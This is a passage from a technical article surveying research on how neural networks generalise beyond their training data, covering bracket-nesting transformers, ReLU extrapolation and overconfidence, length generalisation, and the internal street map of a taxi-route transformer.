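Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule survives from an early stage of training. Every properly nested string starts with an opening bracket, and so do about half of the others, so the rule is useful early on because it gets roughly three quarters of the training labels right. Later the network learns to count, and the new circuit (a group of weights that together carry out one computation) overrides the old one on strings like those in training. The old circuit remains, though, and can determine the answer when a string has equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, which never happened in training.

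Two observations support this account. First, one-layer networks that ended up counting often went through a period in which their out-of-distribution score matched that of the first-symbol rule. Second, the 18 networks in the cluster, which used the first-symbol rule, were all among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so parts of the network that do nothing to reduce the error fade away. Every one-layer network trained with it learned to count. The leftover circuit remains a hypothesis, because the researchers inferred it from the networks' behaviour and did not locate it inside them.

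### Depth, weight decay and seed

Depth had a large effect on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned nesting. Two-layer networks mostly leaned towards it, and only 2% were close to counting. Three-layer networks were less likely to learn nesting than two-layer ones, and their scores varied widely, with 13 of the 90 scoring at least 90% and 20 scoring below 10%.

Weight decay made networks with the same depth behave more alike, but it favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two. If weight decay favours simple rules, which of these two rules is simpler must depend on the network. The number of attention heads (described below) per layer made no significant difference.

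Changing only the random seed often moved the out-of-distribution score by 10 percentage points or more, and by over 90 in the most extreme cases. The seeds for the starting weights and the order of the examples mattered about equally. Results were much less ambiguous for LSTMs, another type of network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes. All the LSTMs scored above 60%, so none had learned the counting rule.

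### Reading the rule from attention patterns

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and collects information from them in those proportions. The bracket networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head divided its weight from that marker, using only in-distribution strings.

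The researchers searched for heads that respond to violations, which are positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far. In `()))`, for example, the running count of opened minus closed brackets is 1, 0, −1, −2, so the third and fourth positions are violations. A head that puts a weight of 0.4 on each violation and 0.1 on each other position separates the two groups perfectly, as does a head with those weights reversed. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated the groups perfectly on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

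Most of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently puts more weight on violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise puts more weight on non-violating positions.

| String | Violations at | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| `)(((` | 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
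| `())(()` | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Among networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

Either type of head was a good sign that a network would follow the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had a detectable head.

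The researchers also tested predictions on held-out networks. Knowing whether a network had a hierarchical head gave an AUROC of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing), and a classifier using general statistics of the attention weights reached 0.88. A prediction based only on depth, weight decay and number of heads did better, at 0.95. However, depth alone determines the outcome in a third of the cases, because one-layer networks have no hierarchical heads and never learn nesting, so this result is weaker evidence against the attention-based predictions than it seems. When the test networks came from a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the prediction from training settings fell to 0.54, while the two based on attention still reached 0.73 and 0.75. The attention-based predictions are therefore most useful for a network unlike those whose behaviour is already known.

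### A head that works against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head in the network spread its attention evenly. Earlier work had shown that uniform attention is enough to check whether brackets balance, so a network can still follow the nesting rule under this ablation.

Networks whose heads detected violations on the out-of-distribution strings got worse at rejecting them, as expected if the heads help apply the rule, but networks whose heads were sign-matching on those strings got better. The sign-matching heads had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though networks that had them were more likely to follow it. The table suggests a possible reason. Every out-of-distribution string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation, and a sign-matching head puts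 its weight on the positions where nothing is wrong. The researchers leave open whether the heads are a by-product of learning to nest or malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

A head's type can also change with the input. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the unfamiliar ones. This may be why ablating heads of either type, as classified on familiar strings, tended to lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

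The ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that can replace a lost mechanism on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. An engineer who ablated these heads and tested only on familiar strings would conclude that they hardly matter.

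### Turning statements into questions

The researchers repeated the study with 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb, "does", is also the main one, and moving it to the front gives the right question. The first auxiliary was the main one in all the training examples, so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

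All 79 models were perfect on held-out examples like those in training, but they again split into two clusters on unfamiliar sentences. The researchers looked for attention heads that put more than 0.2 of their weight on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote its question. Models with such a head were more likely to move the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, and the presence of one predicted this behavior in held-out models with an AUROC of 0.76. The models shared the same settings and differed essentially only in their seeds, so differences in depth or weight decay could not explain the prediction.

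Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so in this task the heads predicted the rule but neither supported nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression in the bracket networks as proof that it can happen, without claiming that it is common.

They list other limits too. Both tasks are artificial, with rules the researchers knew in advance. The method also relies on comparing dozens or hundreds of networks trained on the same task. In larger models, single heads and random variation matter less, and without known candidate rules it is harder to know which internal patterns to look for.

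### Learning to skip written steps

A network can also start with a reliable procedure and lose it through further training. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on counters that wrap around. A counter modulo 3, for instance, starts at 0, adds each input and keeps only the remainder after division by 3. For the inputs 2, 1, 2, 2, it goes through 2, 0, 2 and 1, so the answer is 1.

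The transformers first learned to write out every intermediate value. The researchers then removed these values from the training examples one at a time, starting with the earliest. In the example, the network would first write "2, 0, 2, 1", then "0, 2, 1", then "2, 1", and finally just "1". Networks trained from the start to give only the final answer failed to learn the task with 15 to 25 inputs. Many of the networks trained by gradually removing the steps learned it, with more than 95% accuracy on new sequences like those in training.

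The training sequences used all inputs equally often, but the researchers made large inputs more common in the out-of-distribution test. Networks that wrote out all the steps did about as well as before, or slightly worse. Networks that had learned to skip the steps were far less likely to pass. For counters modulo 3 and 4, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as the researchers removed more steps, although the networks still did well on ordinary sequences. Adding layers helped with a counter modulo 2 but did not fix the problem for counters modulo 3 and 5.

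Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from combining many inputs at once. A network that writes out its steps adds only two numbers at a time, and for a counter modulo 3 there are only nine possible pairs, all common in training. A network that answers directly may have to find the remainder of a much larger total. With 25 inputs, the total averages 25 in training but 40 in the out-of-distribution test, and fewer than one training sequence in a thousand reaches 40. Both procedures give the right answer on nearly all training sequences, but training covers every calculation the test requires only for the step-by-step procedure.

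Networks can skip steps without this loss. For a related task and a simplified one-layer transformer, the researchers prove that gradually removing the steps produces, with high probability, a network that answers every possible input correctly. The component that turns a total into an answer is fixed in advance in that network, whereas the networks in the experiments had to learn it from examples.

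They also trained a network on a mixture of examples with different numbers of written steps, adding a marker for how long the answer should be. This network could answer directly or write out all its steps, and it recovered better out-of-distribution accuracy when it wrote them all out. Networks trained by gradual removal of the steps did not show this recovery.

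## What a network outputs when inputs leave the training range

The networks that had learned to skip steps failed on totals larger than almost any in their training data. They relied on a simple assumption, that inputs would stay within the range covered in training. A network applies the same arithmetic to inputs outside that range as to inputs within it, and for a small network one can calculate the output by hand.

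Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a single unit is flat on one side of a point and slopes in a straight line on the other. Combining units adds more bends, but only finitely many, so the output continues in a straight line beyond the last bend.

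Here are three networks that fit y = x² perfectly at the training inputs 0, 1 and 2:

A(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

B(x) = A(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

C(x) = A(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

| x | x² | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 44 | 4 |

Past x = 2, A rises by 3 per step, B rises by 5 and C stays at 4. The unit that separates them outputs zero for every x up to 2, so no held-out example from the training range can tell them apart. Gradient descent never changes the outgoing weight of a unit whose output is always zero, so that weight stays wherever the random seed put it. (Weight decay would gradually shrink it and bring B and C closer to A.)

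Other kinds of unit produce other errors. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network's output continued in roughly the direction it had at the edge. The sigmoid network, whose units level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU common in transformers. Each GELU unit levels off on one side, but the network contained units facing both ways, so its output kept growing in both directions. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

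### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that as an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, the probability a ReLU network gives to one class approaches 1. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula in each. As α grows, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, every score changes linearly with α, and the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so this margin pushes the probability of that class toward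 1.

Suppose the scores in the last region are 2 + 0.1α for "cat" and 0.2α for "dog". At α = 20 the two classes are equally likely. At α = 50 the network gives "dog" a probability of 95%, and at α = 100 it gives 99.97%, although the input has not become any more like a dog. The theorem covers almost every direction. It requires that no two classes have exactly the same weights in a region, a condition that seems very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network.

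To measure how far an input must be from the training data to produce high confidence, the researchers multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Real images have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But when the researchers moved the enlarged noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of these noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

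Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. They tried to get the same behaviour from ReLU networks by training them to give low confidence on noise. The required factor rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network but stayed at 9.9 for one of the photograph networks. Such training can push the overconfident region further away, but the theorem still applies to any ReLU network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

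### When the straight line is right

A ReLU network's output has finitely many bends along any direction, so it eventually becomes a straight line, though this could happen far outside the training range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that it happens almost as soon as inputs leave that range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions of many ReLU networks just outside it always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The paper also proves that at distance t from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network trained on squared error in infinitely small steps, but the experiments covered ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

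If the true relationship is linear, continuing in a straight line gives the right answer. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough data that extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors outside the range were much larger when one input never varied in training, or when some inputs were always negative.

Most relationships are not linear, but developers can sometimes build the non-linear part into the network. Xu and colleagues' main example is finding the shortest route through a graph, a set of points joined by edges with lengths. A standard algorithm repeats the step

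d(u) ← min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

where d(u) is the shortest distance found so far to point u, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v. A graph neural network has a similar structure, because it repeatedly updates each point using information from its neighbours. If the network's design includes taking the minimum, the learned part only has to add two numbers, which is linear. If the design adds up the neighbours' contributions instead, the learned part has to imitate a minimum. Both designs can do this well on graphs like those in training, but in the experiments the one with the built-in minimum was far more accurate on graphs with unfamiliar sizes and edge lengths. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, later analysed this case in more depth.

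Changing a network's inputs can help it extrapolate a repeating pattern. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, so slightly noisy data from that range cannot distinguish them, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A developer who knows that the pattern repeats can give the network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x. Every new x then maps to a point on a circle that the training data already covered.

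Rewarding a network during training for obeying the right law constrains it less than building the law in. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) examines a network trained to satisfy Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, at times from 0 to 1. The network's error was 3.9% over that period and 31.8% from time 1 to 2. Its average squared violation of the equation rose from about 0.0002 to 0.33. These figures come from a single trained network, and others may do better. *Into the danger zone* (2026) points to a growing body of work in which scientific models predict well much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees suggest.

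### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' outputs moved closer to a fixed value as test sets became less familiar. This is almost the opposite of Hein's theorem and Xu's experiments, which both suggest that outputs become more extreme. The team trained networks on eight datasets of images or text, then tested them on shifted versions, such as photographs with added noise, sketches of familiar objects, or reviews by different customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate small model to tell it from the training data.

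That value was close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. This prediction depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. With squared error, it is the average of the training labels. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class, so a network trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards 10% for each. Some of the networks predicted a range rather than a single number, and they drifted towards a wide range centred on the average.

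Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of networks given rotated digits and noisy photographs. Each layer's weights respond strongly only to the few directions in activation space that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input's activations lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. To isolate the effect of the biases, the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, and the output was close to the best constant guess. They also proved that signals from unfamiliar inputs can easily shrink this way in a simplified kind of network.

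The choice of loss therefore matters for safety. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it abstains. With ten equally common classes, choosing the same class every time earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. If a network is trained to predict the points for each option, its predictions drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining as inputs become less familiar, so it abstains more often. In a standard classifier's training, abstaining is never the right answer, so the classifier keeps choosing labels. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the standard classifier did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

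Outputs don't always drift towards the constant. When the researchers altered digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from it. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant on blurred images, but predicted higher and higher ages on images with speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

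### Larger inputs and stranger inputs

The results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues made inputs larger without changing their pattern, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern and kept the values within their usual limits. An invented two-class example shows both effects. Suppose the last layer receives two features, h₁ and h₂, and training has used only h₁, so the difference between the class scores is 4·h₁.

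| Input | (h₁, h₂) | Score difference | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 0) | 4 | 98% |
| Familiar, ten times larger | (10, 0) | 40 | over 99.99% |
| Strange | (0.1, 1) | 0.4 | 60% |
| Strange, ten times larger | (1, 10) | 4 | 98% |

An unfamiliar pattern brings the probability close to an even guess, but when the input is large, even a slight overlap with the familiar feature produces high confidence. Consistent with this, Hein and colleagues found that their digit network's highest probability averaged only 46% on noise images of ordinary brightness, compared with 99% on real digits. The shift toward an even guess can be weak, though, and one of the photograph networks still averaged 83% on noise.

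Rocha and colleagues explain the conflict partly by the type of output, because a network that predicts an unlimited number can produce outputs that grow without bound, while softmax probabilities cannot. Softmax does limit the output, but the network can still give a wrong answer a probability of 99.9%.

Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation, so making all the values ten times larger doesn't change the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps a network's average output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Like Xu's theorem, the result applies to infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent. The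 guarantee depends on that training, because other weights that fit the same data equally well can still give unbounded outputs.

In another experiment, ordinary networks were trained on structural data from proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.60 on proteins in the training range and 0.50 on larger ones. Without layer normalisation, R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the predictions for larger proteins were more extreme. But networks with layer normalisation did worse when the true relationship was a straight line, because their bounded outputs levelled off soon after leaving the training range, whereas the plain network continued the line.

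Normalisation does not seem to cause the drift towards a constant, since Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with and without it.

### Transformers and longer sequences

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that normalising just before a transformer's output keeps its predictions within fixed limits, while normalising only inside the network does not. A transformer with such limits cannot match even y = x² once x² exceeds them.

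For models that read text, input length is often the property most likely to leave the training range. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (October 2026), Zhu and Chiang measured performance on longer inputs using one-layer transformers that read strings of 0s and 1s. They trained the models on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them at ten times that length, with 20 random seeds per task. Guessing would score about 50%.

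| Task | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|
| Give the first symbol | 100% |
| Say whether 1s are in the majority | 82.6% |
| Give the symbol at a stated position | 59.6% |

The third task looks easy, and the networks had learned it at the training lengths. To solve it, a network has to give position k a higher attention score than any other position, for every possible k. Zhu and Chiang worked out how a small error in the weights affects this. In a simplified case, the score of the next position minus the score of the correct one is

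2χk² + χk + δ

where χ and δ are combinations of weights. This difference has to be negative, and ideally χ is exactly zero. Take χ = 0.0001 and δ = −1 (illustrative values). At k = 50 the difference is about −0.5, so the correct position wins. At k = 500 it is about +49, and the network reads the wrong symbol. The error was in the weights all along, but it was too small to matter at any length in training.

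The researchers also calculated what share of all possible weight settings, within fixed limits, solves each task perfectly on strings of length n. For the first-symbol task, the share does not shrink as n grows. For the stated-position task, it falls like 1/n³, so making the strings ten times longer cuts the share to about a thousandth. When Zhu and Chiang redesigned the network so that the k² term no longer grew with length, accuracy on this task rose to 85.1%. The share of good settings does not perfectly predict accuracy. In the majority task, adding wave-like position codes made the share shrink faster, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%.

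Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, offer another reason why length causes trouble. They trained networks on the wrap-around counters described earlier and found that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length, so training at one length helps little at another and sometimes hurts. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTMs in the bracket experiment, reuse the same step at every length. The more a network shared between lengths within the training range, the better it did beyond that range. But recurrent networks also failed on longer sequences when they were trained to read the whole input before writing out the intermediate totals.

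In principle, a transformer's outputs on enough short inputs can determine its outputs on longer ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings. But the theorem requires agreement on every one of those shorter strings, and there are more than 2 × 10¹⁵ strings of 51 binary symbols. The inputs to Networks A, B and C are not limited to fixed precision, so these networks can agree on every number from 0 to 2 and still differ outside that range.

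Theories of what transformers can compute do not yet reliably predict which tasks a trained transformer will still perform well when input length changes. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven of these theories with experiments. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy, partly because training may not find a solution even when one exists. Success on longer inputs also depended on how the network encoded positions, and different tasks needed different encodings. Large pre-trained language models behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so the accuracies Zhu and Chiang measured may not apply to a chatbot.

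## Learned models of an environment: street maps and planetary orbits

A string of symbols can also record a journey, and predicting the next symbol means predicting where a traveller can go. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings describing car journeys through Manhattan. Each string lists an origin, a destination and a compass direction for each intersection, followed by an end marker. The transformers received only these strings, not the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. To predict legal turns, they could have built a world model, in this case an internal map of the streets, but a cruder method might also have worked.

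The researchers prepared three sets of rides. The first used the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi trips. The second added simulated traffic, which changed the best route. The third used random walks, which started anywhere and turned at random for up to about 100 moves. Each walk's endpoint became its destination.

The networks, each trained on one set, did very well on ordinary tests. The next move they rated most likely was almost always legal, meaning that a street led that way. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

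Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore designed a harder test, called compression. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. They sampled 30 continuations after one route, then checked whether the network gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The shortest-path network passed in 10% of cases, the traffic network in 5% and the random-walk network in 50%.

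Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. An algorithm traced 6,400 routes over the real streets and added a false street only where a route made an illegal move. Even for the random-walk network, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, the researchers randomly altered moves in correct routes to match the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

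### The detour test

In the detour test, the network proposes a move, and with a fixed probability the researchers replace it with another legal one. They choose the replacement at random for random detours, and use the legal move the network ranked lowest for adversarial detours. They always leave some route to the destination open. The table gives the percentage of valid rides with random detours, then with adversarial ones.

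| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 / 99 | 96 / 96 | 99 / 99 |
| 1% | 69 / 66 | 52 / 64 | 99 / 100 |
| 10% | 8 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 100 / 100 |
| 50% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 93 |
| 75% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 74 / 51 |

Without detours, the shortest-path and random-walk networks perform about equally well. At a detour rate of 10%, the shortest-path network almost stops working, while the random-walk network is unaffected. The random-walk network gets noticeably worse only when the researchers override most of its moves.

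The shortest-path network's training routes average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly 68% of rides (0.99³⁸) would contain no detour. The network completed almost exactly that share of rides in the 1% row, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

In the shortest-path data, every earlier move lies on the best route to the stated destination. The network could rely on that, but a detour breaks the assumption. In a random walk, any legal move can follow any other, so a forced turn looks much like an ordinary one.

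The shortest-path and random-walk networks also differ in size and in the amount of training data. The traffic network helps to separate these causes, because it has the same 1.5 billion weights as the random-walk network and processed more text in total, yet it collapsed as early as the shortest-path network. However, its data contained only a third as many different rides as the random-walk network's, so the number of routes may matter as well as their kind.

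The same contrast appears in the board game Othello. When 10% of moves were random detours, a network trained on championship games produced a valid game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on synthetic games.

### A map inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about its map. The network has 48 layers, and its main activations at each step of a ride are a list of 1,600 numbers.

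They first looked for features that represent intersections. Each intersection's feature was the direction they got by averaging the activations over many visits to it and subtracting the average over all intersections. At layer 18, choosing the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

To test whether the network uses these features, the researchers edited the taxi's position in the network's activations. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection X and one move east of intersection T. A taxi at X should go north. The researchers subtracted X's feature from the activations and added T's, which should make the network choose east if it relies on these features. In 200 trials, the network chose the correct move for T 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they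 added a random intersection's feature instead, and never when they made no edit.

The features also carry information about streets. Passing an intersection's feature through the network's output step gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the network represents where each street leads, the researchers inserted an intersection's feature, gave the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

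The network tracks the taxi by updating a running estimate of its position, rather than adding up all the moves from the origin each time. The researchers could normally read the current position from the network 99.8% of the time. This fell only to 99.0% when they erased the record of past moves, but to 14.8% when they erased the past positions. Keeping only the most recent past position raised accuracy to 60.0%, and keeping the last six raised it to 91.7%. The network therefore computes each position from a window of recent ones, so later estimates depend on earlier ones being right.

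Choosing among the legal moves also requires what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in activation space where the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination. The angle was typically about 18 degrees off the true bearing. When the researchers set it by hand, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction with about the same error.

For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass cut the share of rides that reached the goal from 94% to 23%, though at least 99.5% of moves remained legal. A test that checked only whether moves were legal would have missed this drop.

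### Superposition and the wrong intersection

The network can make illegal moves even if its map is good. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to how the map is stored. The 4,516 intersection features lie mostly within 244 dimensions, which can hold at most 244 mutually perpendicular directions. The features must therefore overlap, so activating one partly activates others. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

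Overlap is harmless while the signal for the true position is strong. Suppose one wrong intersection has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the true one (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), while another has a similarity of 0.38. Noise can add to the reading of a wrong feature without changing that of the true one. In the worst case, the wrong reading is

c · signal + √(1 − c²) · noise

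where c is the cosine similarity. The two similarities match averages that the researchers found in different kinds of error, but the signal and noise values below are invented.

| Signal | Noise | True intersection | Similar wrong one (0.65) | Less similar wrong one (0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

In the first row, the true intersection has the highest reading. With more noise, the similar intersection has a higher reading than the true one, and when the signal weakens, even the less similar intersection does.

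Most of the network's errors about the taxi's position are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the taxi is at an intersection with exits to the north and east, the feature most likely to replace the true one belongs to another intersection with the same exits. The next move is then still legal, and the window of recent positions can correct the estimate afterwards.

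### Where the network fails

The false map is based on 6,400 routes from what Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. Origins and destinations in this test are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network still reached the destination on 81% of these routes, and the researchers could read its position correctly 99% of the time, but 8.5% of the routes included an illegal move.

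The position signal is normally weaker when the destination is far away and gets stronger as the ride goes on. But when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, the signal drops sharply. These states make up 0.1% of states in training and 5.4% in the stress test, where they account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. An illegal move in the stress test is therefore more than 20 times as likely in these states as in the rest.

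The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the activations just before each one. They then removed only the noise from the part of the activations that encodes position, and measured how much of the probability of an illegal move this removed.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | State of the position signal | Illegal probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong but partly similar intersection is most active | 80% |
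| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but others still promote illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is very weak, and an unrelated intersection is most active | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and noise is high | 74% |

Another 6% happened by chance. The network picks moves at random according to their probabilities, and in these cases it picked an illegal move even though illegal moves had a combined probability below 0.1%. The remaining 0.5% fit none of the categories.

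Other edits fit the same explanation. Raising the true signal to a normal level cut the illegal probability by 56% in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. Removing just the most active wrong intersection cut it by 55% in fatal slips but only 34% in full corruption, where the loss of the true signal matters more than any single wrong intersection.

Detours lead to the same weakness in a different way. Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 rides with adversarial detours at a rate of 75%. The network made an illegal move in 25.6% of them and stopped at the wrong place in another 10.7%. The success rate was 63.6%, higher than the 51% in the original table, which had a standard error of 5 points. A single forced move did not noticeably disturb the position signal, but repeated ones kept the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, on routes to which the network assigned very low probability. Both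 conditions weaken the signal. Full corruption accounted for about half of the illegal moves.

Finally, the researchers added the true intersection's feature after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, detour success from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the diagnosis of a weak position signal, but more than a quarter of detour rides still failed, so the weak signal may not be the only problem. A deployed network could not use this repair, because the researchers took the true position from the real map.

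### What the two teams disagree about

The teams agree that the network makes illegal moves under stress, but they disagree about whether those moves reveal a bad map. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its outputs. They say it has recovered the map if, after any route, it accepts exactly the continuations that the real streets allow, and the random-walk network fails this test. Beckmann and colleagues instead look for internal features that match the streets and that the network uses to choose its moves. The random-walk network largely meets that standard.

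An illegal turn can come from a wrong map and a correct position, or from a correct map and a wrong position. A drawing made from the turns treats every error as a false street, so a taxi that loses its place leaves impossible streets behind. The comparison with randomly altered routes could not rule this out, because it spread errors evenly, while the network's real errors cluster in particular states. (The theorem by Bellot and colleagues describes the general problem, that different world models can produce the same behaviour.)

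The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A continuation to a distant destination takes about 85 moves, so one improbable move among some 2,500 can make a pair fail.

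Vafa and colleagues had checked whether the 1% threshold caused the random-walk network's poor results. With a threshold of one in a million, the network's compression score rose to 0.99, but it then recognised only 11% of the continuations that should distinguish situations. So no threshold made its outputs consistent with the map, and the internal evidence does not change that.

The difference between having a bad map and losing track of the taxi's position on a good one matters to a developer, though not to a passenger, because the two faults may call for different fixes. If the map is missing, the network needs data from which it can learn the streets. If the position signal fails late in long rides, more training on such rides might be enough, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest, although they have not tried it.

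### Networks with a compass but little map

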